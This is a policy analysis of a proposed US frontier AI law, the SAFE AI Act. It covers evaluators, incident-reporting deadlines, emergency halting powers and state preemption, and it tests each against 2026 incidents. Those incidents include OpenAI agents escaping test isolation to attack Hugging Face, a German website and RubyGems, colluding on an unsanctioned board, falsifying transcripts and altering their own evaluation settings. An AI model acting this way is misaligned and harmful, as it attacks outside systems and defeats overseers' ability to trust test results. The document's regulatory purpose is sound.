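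People who can do this work are also scarce. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and the two organizations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated people at the client would normally have to withdraw.

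Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms for METR, but those terms do not address Gyges's main points. Anthropic can still withdraw the access, and six people is a small team for a company of its size. The social ties are harder to avoid, because most people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have worked at the labs, studied with people who did, or hope to work there. Government evaluators would come from the same small group.

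The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which deals with the problem of authority. CAISI's present budget could pay for a team of six at each of five companies, though CAISI has other work to do. Hiring thirty qualified people at government salaries would probably be harder than finding the money.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set standards before sending in examiners. Within six months, federal agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories would publish a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards for each, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If agencies took about as long under the SAFE AI Act, they would have a year left before most duties began.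 Six months seems feasible for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because experts can describe the dangerous tasks and test whether a model helps with them. It seems very optimistic for loss of control, for the reasons Cotra gives.

Accreditation would let the government approve private evaluators instead of employing every evaluator itself, and the FRONTIER Act relies on licensed organizations of this kind. Accreditation could increase the supply of evaluators, and its requirements could naturally include rules about conflicts of interest. Congress took a similar approach to auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies, and it required the lead partner on each audit to hand over to someone else after five years. But an accrediting body has to know what competent evaluation looks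 like. If it started before evaluation methods were settled, it might approve firms for their paperwork rather than their competence.

Accreditation also doesn't settle who pays the evaluators. The accountants' clients still pay them, and an AI evaluator that relied on a few developers for its income would find it hard to give them bad news. Congress could instead charge developers a levy and let the regulator choose and pay the evaluators. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, more than three times CAISI's appropriation.

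Of these options, government testing is the best place to begin, mainly because federal evaluators would have the legal power to demand access and could report a worrying result directly to someone able to act on it. The methods they develop could also later become the standard for accrediting private firms. But access is not enough by itself. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The draft would have a better chance of avoiding this if it set a deadline for developers to fix each serious problem that evaluators find.

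Developers will need outside auditors well before any of this could be in place. The White House's SI (superintelligence) Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. That left 27 days, with no accreditation system and few organizations experienced enough to do the work. Developers that hire their own auditors also choose them and decide whether to keep them. Some companies may hire serious evaluators and give them access like METR's at Anthropic, while others may hire a consultancy to read their documents. Both could meet the deadline, since it requires only that they hire someone.

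## Incident reporting, and how it would have applied to OpenAI in 2026

The government would depend on developers' own reports to learn of problems that embedded evaluators miss. The November release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office did not define an incident or state how quickly and to whom a company must report one, or what would stay confidential. Hashim and colleagues do not describe the reporting rule in the draft.

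Jacobs's complaint about models that escape their tests and hack other companies suggests that the sponsors want such events reported. A definition of a reportable incident that left them out would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Reports would most naturally go to the new regulator in the Commerce Department, and the civil penalties Jacobs promised would presumably apply to a company that failed to report.

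The sponsors have several precedents for the reporting deadline. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give companies 72 hours, and the Great American AI Act would give them 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the website LessWrong. Existing state laws set the same two deadlines, 15 days in California and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* discusses. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 are a good test of these options.

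### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, attributes the attack mainly to an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.

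METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Some also falsified transcripts of their own work. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover (quoted in Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

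The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. According to a company account that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five of them built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. A reporting rule limited to harm outside the company would not cover this, even though a model that can alter its own tests is a serious problem for everyone who relies on the results.

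OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the public and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier models. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). That allegation concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not how quickly it told anyone about them.

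### The German website

The other incident happened earlier, in May 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. It became public later, on 4 September, when Reuters reported it and said that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks before "but kept it under wraps", according to Irwin. By then 20 members of the House had signed a letter asking the Speaker for open hearings with the heads of AI companies, presumably without knowing that agents had broken out in May as well.

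OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra the evening before the Reuters story. Irwin describes the model as much harder to monitor than the company's previous ones. A regulator deciding how closely to look at that release would have wanted to know about the German website.

| | Hugging Face | German website |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026, starting before 9 July | May 2026 |
| When OpenAI knew | Not dated by the Institute for Law & AI | Weeks before 4 September |
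| When a government learned | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, on a date the institute does not give | Irwin mentions no notice to any government |
| When the public learned | From OpenAI, by August at the latest | 4 September, from Reuters |

### How a definition can miss an incident

Although OpenAI reported to the AI Office, the Institute for Law & AI thinks European law does not handle such cases well. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

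The Hugging Face break-in fits none of these easily. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the EU's sense, and the public record does not point to a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which in this part of the law seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, 700 agents could attack another company without anyone having to report it.

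The gap is largely an accident of drafting. The EU's lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems built for a particular use, such as sorting job applications. They kept that definition when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their examples include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a person or the model itself copies the model's parameters out of a secure environment. The institute infers from the "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording. But neither document binds companies or courts, so a developer could still defend the literal reading.

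Two other incidents suggest that this matters in practice. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks the unclear definition may be part of the reason. A company may also keep quiet because it expects nobody to find out. A better definition would not change that, but it would stop a company from claiming it had no duty to report.

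At least on a narrow reading, the EU's rule also covers only models that a developer has put on the European market, so the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face might not by itself have triggered the duty to report. The use of GPT-5.6 Sol brought the incident more clearly within the act, and the institute argues that OpenAI then had to report on every model that played a significant part. If OpenAI had released Sol a few weeks later, or used only the internal model in the test, its duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

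California's SB 53 does cover internal models but sets a very high bar for harm. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control, only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers only incidents that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' falsified transcripts might qualify if OpenAI judged that they showed such an increase. A company is badly placed to judge this about itself, and a regulator would struggle to prove the company wrong.

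The institute recommends that California instead define incidents by observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, or unauthorized access to the parameters of an unreleased model. Developers would have to report these events whether or not any harm followed. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) takes a similar approach in its July text, where three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm.

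| Definition | Hugging Face | German website |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Probably covered | Covered if the breach counts as serious and a model on the market took part |
| California's SB 53 | Missed, unless the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably missed |
| Institute for Law & AI's proposal | Covered | Covered |

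The SAFE AI Act would do best with a definition like the one in the last row. It would also need to place the reporting duty on the developer, whether or not the model involved is a frontier model. Public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. If the federal law used the same threshold and covered only incidents with models above it, OpenAI might not have had to report the role of the model most responsible for the attack. The institute would solve this by requiring a frontier developer to report incidents with any of its foundation models, including those still in training.

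### When reports would have been due

If the definition covered both incidents, the due dates would depend on when OpenAI learned of each. "Weeks" in the Reuters report could mean two weeks or many more. The next table gives the due dates for three possible discovery dates. The middle column uses the five days that the EU's code of practice allows for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

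| OpenAI learned of the German website on | Due within 72 hours | Due within 5 days | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August (four weeks before the story) | 10 August | 12 August | 22 August |
| 14 August (three weeks) | 17 August | 19 August | 29 August |
| 21 August (two weeks) | 24 August | 26 August | 5 September |

In all three cases, a 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report the incident to the regulator before it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Under a 15-day rule, if OpenAI had learned of the incident on 21 August, it could have waited until 5 September to report it, two days after the release and a day after the German website was in the news. Fifteen days is too long for a company that may be about to release a new model.

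The dates for the Hugging Face break-in are less certain. If OpenAI had discovered it only on 19 July, for example, a report would have been due on 22 July under a 72-hour rule and on 3 August under a 15-day rule. If the law counted the agents' escape as a separate incident, the reporting period could have started before they reached Hugging Face. But a company that noticed the escape would presumably have stopped the agents itself. An early report would then have been most useful to other developers, who could have checked their test environments for the same weakness.

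Three days is not long enough to understand an incident like this. METR did not publish an account of how the agents had cooperated until August, and investigators could not trust every transcript because some agents had falsified theirs. A first report should therefore contain only what the company knows, and the company should have to correct and extend it later. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description, and it leaves later corrections optional. The federal law could improve on this by requiring a full account after, say, 30 days, and making the company preserve its records in the meantime.

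The longest delay in the German case came before OpenAI discovered the incident, so a faster reporting deadline would not have shortened it. If OpenAI learned of the incident on 7 August, at least 68 days had already passed since the agents took over the site. A reporting duty that starts at discovery can even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. The institute would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. Such a requirement may be as important to the SAFE AI Act as the deadline. An alert in May might have led OpenAI to tighten its test environments before the agents reached Hugging Face in July.

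### Broad definitions and too many reports

A definition of a reportable incident that includes every time a model gets around a control will also include many trivial events. For example, an agent that lacks permission to open a file may find another copy and read that instead. Reporting each such case would take up engineers' time and could make important reports easier to miss.

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. They face heavy penalties for missing one but almost none for reporting too many. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up. An AI law with a vague definition of an incident and large fines would give developers the same reason to report everything.

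There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, but each runs a very large number of agents. If five companies each ran a million agent tasks a day, and an agent got around a control in one of every 100,000 tasks, the companies would together file 50 reports a day, or 18,250 a year. At four hours per report, reading them would take 73,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about 40 people. CAISI's current budget would pay for roughly 50 evaluators, so only about 10 would be left to test models.

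These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but a fairly simple solution would be for developers to report a short list of grave events within 72 hours and put the rest in a quarterly summary. The list would include any case where a model gained access to an outside system without permission, falsified records of its work, or interfered with its own evaluation. If one event in a hundred were on the list, the regulator would receive about 180 urgent reports a year, which four people could handle even at 40 hours each. Both OpenAI incidents would have been on the list, and so would RubyGems.

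Companies would then be tempted to put embarrassing events in the quarterly summary. The draft's embedded evaluators could check for this by reading a random sample of the logs. They would also be well placed to notice when a supposedly minor event kept recurring, which can be a better warning than a single dramatic event.

Near misses are harder to define. The institute would have developers report them, along with anything else they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. An honest company would know what it had to report under this broader duty, but to enforce it against a dishonest one, the regulator would have to prove what the company believed. The duty can therefore only supplement a list of observable events.

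Any list will also become outdated, so the institute would let California's regulator add categories without new legislation. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could do the same and write a first list into the law, so that reporting would not have to wait for an agency's rule.

### The price of silence

The Great American AI Act's maximum fine is $1 million a day. At that rate, a company that learned of the German website on 7 August and said nothing about it until 4 September would have faced a fine of up to $25 million under a 72-hour reporting rule, or up to $13 million under a 15-day rule. Both sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size.

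The draft's liability provision gives developers more reason to stay silent about incidents, because a report to the government could lead to a lawsuit. Suppose a break-in would cost the developer $50 million in damages if it became known, and had a 30% chance of coming out without a report. A developer that cared only about money would stay silent unless the fine for silence exceeded about $117 million, which would take almost four months to build up at $1 million a day. If the chance of exposure were 60%, a fine of about $33 million would be enough. Protecting employees who talk to evaluators could therefore encourage reporting as much as a much larger fine would, by making exposure more likely.

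Congress could also make reporting less risky for developers. The institute points to aviation, where people who report a safety problem can receive protection from sanctions. In the American program, run by NASA, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. A similar rule would make sense for near misses and minor breaches of the SAFE AI Act. It would be too generous for an attack on another company, since a developer could then escape a fine for reckless testing by reporting the attack. The EU's code is more modest and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

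Whatever its merits, California's lawsuit may make developers more cautious about disclosing incidents. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in, and the state sued it about four months later. OpenAI could hardly have kept that attack secret, since the victim was a well-known technology company. But the owner of a small website might never notice a break-in, or might not know whose agents were responsible.

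Confidentiality would also encourage frank reports, and some details have to stay secret because other attackers could use them. But SB 53 restricts sharing rather heavily. The state may share reports with the federal government and some state bodies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure, and the public gets only an annual summary. The federal law could keep the technical details confidential while requiring the developer to tell the victim at once and the regulator to warn other developers.

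The public could receive a short notice about a month after the report, giving the date, the kind of event and whether the company had fixed the problem. If OpenAI had reported the German website on 10 August, a notice 30 days later would have appeared on 9 September, five days after the Reuters story.

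## Emergency power, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders. Even without such a law, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw two powerful models from public use.

### What the bill would allow

Jacobs's standard for an order is a "serious and immediate danger". Neither the November release from Jacobs's office nor Hashim and colleagues' account explains what evidence the Secretary would need, how long an order could last, or when the developer would get a hearing or could go to court.

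Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published shortly before the draft came out, objects that "serious and immediate danger" is a matter of judgment and can't be measured. Most emergency powers also depend on judgment, but a mine inspector judging whether a tunnel is about to collapse can draw on a long record of accidents, while an official judging a new AI model has very little to go on.

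Congress could make the judgment easier by naming some of the events that justify an order. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, does this in defining the risks it covers, which include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Both happened in the Hugging Face break-in. The SAFE AI Act could treat such events as strong evidence of danger and keep the general wording for unforeseen cases.

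The Secretary would also need a way to find out about the danger. During the 18 months before most of the bill's other measures take effect, the Secretary could probably halt a model but would have no embedded evaluators and perhaps no mandatory incident reports. Evidence would have to come from voluntary tests, intelligence agencies, state regulators or other companies. Starting mandatory reporting on the same day as the emergency power would be a simple improvement.

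It also matters which uses of a model an order could stop. A power to take products off the market would not have applied to the unreleased model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Jacobs's phrase, "stop dangerous models", is broad enough to include internal use, but the legal text would have to make that clear.

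Due process allows the government to act first and hold the hearing afterwards if the danger is urgent enough. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a surface coal mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The closure lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a hearing, and the operator could then go to court. The sponsors could copy most of these procedures.

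### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Obernolte and Trahan described it in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as a call for developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). At about the same time, Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong.

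On 12 June the Commerce Department intervened anyway, placing export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the version for general use. Without those safeguards, the model would find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. This explains the controls on Fable 5 better than those on Mythos 5, for which Roll Call gives no separate reason.

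The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and the models were back on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew them.

It is hard to know whether the danger justified this. People have found ways around the safeguards of nearly every major model, and if that were enough for an emergency order, the Secretary could halt any of them. The argument for acting was that Fable 5 was unusually good at hacking, so a bypass was far more useful to an attacker. But defenders also lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Under the SAFE AI Act's standard, the government would have had to argue that the danger was immediate as well as serious. That would have been easier if it could show that attackers already knew how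 to bypass the safeguards, or soon would.

The government took a softer approach with OpenAI, which initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked it to. Because this was only a request, there was no order to appeal. The limit also did not cover OpenAI's own use of the model, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside the company's tests.

Lawfare concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. The Institute for Law & AI also called it a "de facto licensing regime" and wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible. Suppose a company finished a powerful model in July 2026. No law required it to get permission before release. But it had just watched the government force one competitor to withdraw its best products and persuade another to hold back, so its lawyers would very likely have advised it to get the government's agreement first.

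A company in this position may be worse off than under a formal licensing law. Such a law would normally set out what an applicant has to show and how long the government has to decide, and the company could challenge a refusal. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

The comparison with licensing is imperfect because the department acted against Anthropic after the models were in use. Two cases are also too few to show how often the government intervenes. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

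### Export controls and an emergency order compared

| | Export controls, June 2026 | SAFE AI Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General powers over exports | A power written for dangerous AI models |
| Reason | A way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic | A serious and immediate danger |
| Who loses access | Foreign nationals by law, all users in practice | Depends on the order |
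| Time limit | No fixed limit; 19 days offline | Not stated by the sponsors or by Hashim and colleagues |
| Review | Very limited | "Due process", with no steps described |
| Publicity | Explanation came from Anthropic | No duty to publish described |

The department's export powers rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed to keep militarily useful goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The act fits a hosted chatbot poorly, because a foreign user of Fable 5 receives text but never the model. The government can argue that some of that text is sensitive technology, such as instructions for breaking into a computer system, but a court might well doubt that this justified controls on the whole model.

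A company would struggle to get a court to decide the question. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 law from the usual requirements for public comment and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but these cases are harder to win. They can also take months, and Anthropic had its models back in less than three weeks.

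If the SAFE AI Act had been in force with the same procedure as the mining law, Anthropic could have asked for relief on 12 June and had an answer by 17 June. The government might have refused, but it would have had to defend its decision two weeks before the models came back. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, because the models came back before it would have expired on 12 July.

An emergency order could also cover dangers that export controls miss. Export law governs who receives a technology, so if a company runs a dangerous model on American computers with only American staff, there may be no export to control, even if the model is trying to escape. An emergency power that covers internal use would let the government stop the company from running the model.

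But the bill would probably not prevent the government from using export controls again. Neither the sponsors' release nor Hashim and colleagues' account mentions any limit on them, and courts rarely read a new law as implicitly repealing an older one. The same department would control both emergency orders and export restrictions, so a Secretary who wanted to halt a model could choose either. An emergency order would involve a hearing and perhaps a judge, while an export restriction would receive almost no review, so an official with weak evidence would have a strong reason to choose the restriction.

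To prevent this, Congress would have to limit the older power. It could treat any export restriction that in practice removes a model from American users as an emergency order, with the same time limit and right to a hearing. Ordinary export controls, such as a ban on sending a model's parameters to China, would not change.

Companies might abuse such a clause by claiming that they could not tell foreign users from American ones. The law would therefore have to require developers of the most capable models to have a workable way of checking nationality. This would reduce privacy, since millions of Americans might have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot. Applying the check only to the most dangerous uses, such as searching for security flaws, would limit the loss of privacy.

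### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Their AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

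The department could order a company to throttle a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend its operations or shut it down, depending on the severity of the threat. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

This range of orders would have been useful in June. If the trouble with Fable 5 was that it would find and exploit security flaws, the department could have ordered Anthropic to block that use or limit it to vetted customers, while leaving the model available to everyone else for ordinary work. Such an order works only if the company can carry it out. Anthropic had no way to cut off only foreign nationals, so it responded to a restriction on them by withdrawing its models from everyone.

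The Kill Switch bill deals with this by requiring companies to build controls in advance that can stop a model's operations, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the whole system down. Hashim and colleagues mention no such duty in the SAFE AI Act. The Bureau of AI similarly argues that emergency orders in general are of little use if nobody has tested the shutdown or worked out which other systems depend on the model. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could adopt the duty and require a drill every year.

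Companies would also have to keep forensic records of incidents, including the model's parameters and telemetry (the automatic record of what a system did). Investigators could use telemetry that a model cannot alter to check for falsified transcripts like those in the Hugging Face case.

A company that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That may still be too low. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, half of it from the model the government wants to halt, would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue by shutting the model down for 19 days, the length of Anthropic's withdrawal. The maximum fine for refusing would be $380 million. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to one of the developer's older models, and few large companies would openly defy the government. But a daily fine is a weak way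 to enforce an emergency order. A court injunction would be stronger, because executives who disobey one can go to jail.

If Congress passed both bills, two departments could give the same company different orders about the same model. Homeland Security knows more about cyberattacks, and Commerce would have the evaluators inside the companies. Congress could avoid conflicting orders by giving the power to one department and requiring it to consult the other.

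### How much evidence an order should need

Anthropic has proposed a much stricter test. Its draft of a federal bill, which Politico published in October, would have the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the draft would arguably make it harder to legally stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that other safety advocates were angry too and that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

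Federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, before the other side has had a chance to respond. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days. If a judge had issued one against Anthropic on 12 June, it would have expired by 26 June unless the judge extended it.

The greater difficulty with Anthropic's draft is what the government would have to prove. Officials who learn of a bypass like the one Amazon's researchers found can show that the model helps with hacking, but can hardly show that 50 people are about to die. Neely expects the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof to determine how well the bill works, and the same will be true of the SAFE AI Act.

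A rough calculation suggests that a short order should need less evidence than a long one. The same developer would lose about $68 million in revenue for each day its model was offline. A three-day halt would therefore cost about $205 million, and would be worth ordering if it had more than a 2% chance of preventing an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. A 19-day halt would cost $1.3 billion and would need a chance of about 13%. These figures leave out the cost to customers, which would raise both percentages, and any deaths from the attack, which would lower them.

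It would make sense to let the Secretary halt a model for three days on credible evidence of a serious danger, and to require a judge's approval for anything longer. During those three days, the government could run its own tests on the model while the developer fixes the fault. The judge could review classified evidence in private. To halt a model for several weeks, the government should have to show that a milder restriction would not be enough.

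### Abuse, error and copies

The most obvious fear about an emergency power is that a president could use it against a company that had displeased the White House. Even a threat to take a company's main product offline could make it cooperate on something unrelated. Supporters can fairly reply that the government already has this power through export controls, with fewer restrictions. A law that required written reasons, an early hearing and an automatic end date would make abuse harder to hide. But this reply is convincing only if the law also stops the government from using export controls for the same purpose.

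Favoritism is harder to prevent. A Secretary could halt one company's model and leave a friendly company's equally dangerous model alone. Courts can review an order, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to act. Congress could require the Secretary to answer in writing whenever a government evaluator recommends an order, and to send the answer to the relevant committees. A related provision of the FRONTIER Act would have evaluators refer dangerous cases to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

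Honest mistakes are probably a more common problem. An official who fails to stop a disaster will be blamed, while halting a safe model mostly hurts the company and its customers. Officials may therefore be too quick to halt models. Customers deserve some protection too, since a hospital or bank that depends on one model could be in trouble within minutes of a shutdown. An order could give essential services a few hours' notice, unless the model was actively attacking something.

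Compensating companies whose models turn out to be safe would be fair in principle. But if compensation for a mistaken order could exceed $1 billion, many times CAISI's annual budget, the Secretary might not issue one even when the danger was real. A fast hearing limits the damage from a mistaken order and discourages action less.

Emergency orders are weakest against models that are already beyond the developer's control. Once a company has published a model's parameters, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight modern AI chips. Thousands of organizations, many of them outside the United States, could therefore run their own copies. Emergency orders are just as weak against a model that someone has stolen, or one that has copied itself to another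 computer.

The bill's separate power to block a release would be much more useful here, because the government could act before anyone could download the model. Until that power takes effect, the government would have to use an emergency order instead. The sponsors should make clear that the Secretary can use such an order to stop the publication of a model's parameters, not just to shut down a model already in use.

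An order would still work for models that developers keep on their own computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading ones. It could do some good even after a copy had escaped. One server can run a stolen model, but running thousands of agents at once takes a large data center, and there are far fewer of those. An order to the companies that rent out computing power could therefore cut off the biggest operations. But Jacobs spoke only of stopping models, and Hashim and colleagues do not say whether the Secretary could give orders to anyone other than the developer.

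## The federal floor and the state laws above it

The SAFE AI Act would add federal duties to those that California, New York and Illinois already impose on frontier developers. In her office's November release, Rep. Sara Jacobs described the proposal as "empowering states to adopt stronger protections for their communities". Neither the release nor Hashim and colleagues give the wording of the clause on state law. Hashim and colleagues report only that the draft leaves stronger state laws in place. They say the same of its two main rivals, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

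### What a floor permits

The federal minimum wage sets a floor of $7.25 an hour. Employers in California must pay the state's minimum, which is more than twice as high. It is easy to tell which rule is stronger because both are dollar amounts.

AI rules are harder to rank. Suppose federal law requires a full account of an incident within 15 days, and a state requires a two-line notice within 72 hours. Neither rule is clearly stronger, because the state's notice comes sooner but the federal account contains more information. If the clause protects any state rule that a company can obey while also obeying federal law, the developer must file both. If it protects only "stronger" rules, the developer could argue that the state's rule is different but not stronger, and that federal law therefore displaces it.

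Congress faced this problem in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers the privacy of bank customers. The act leaves in place state laws that give people greater protection, and a federal agency decides which laws qualify. A similar clause in the SAFE AI Act would settle disputes faster than the courts could, but it might let the Commerce Department decide which of California's rules stay in force. Protecting every state rule that a company can follow alongside the federal ones would be simpler and safer.

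Even a broad clause preserving state law may not protect every state rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal safety standard deliberately let car makers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not sue under state law over the lack of an airbag, even though the federal statute had a clause preserving such lawsuits. The SAFE AI Act draft could raise the same problem because it seems to let a company specify its own limit on how fast its models improve. If California then set a lower limit, the company could argue that Congress had meant to leave the choice to developers. The sponsors could prevent that argument by stating that any choice the federal rules allow is only a minimum.

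### The three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, and it has since become law. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
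|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Broadly the same |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | Broadly the same |
| Main duties | Published safety framework, report on each new model | Much the same, overseen by a new state office | Safety framework and transparency |
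| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audit | No | No | Apparently yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Within the same range |

The entry on audits in Illinois is an inference. In a Bloomberg Government article, Obernolte and Trahan listed auditing among the aims of laws and proposals in the three states. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, so Obernolte and Trahan were presumably referring to Illinois.

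None of these laws lets a state stop a model because it is dangerous. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. In New York, for example, the legislature passed a version in June 2025 that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor's changes cut both maximums by at least 90%.

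The SAFE AI Act would therefore make its largest changes in the areas that state law covers least. Developers in all three states would for the first time have to let government staff test their models and meet safety standards set by the government. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release, which no state official can do under these laws. The change would be a little smaller in Illinois if its law already provides for auditors, though checking whether a company followed its own framework is different from testing its models.

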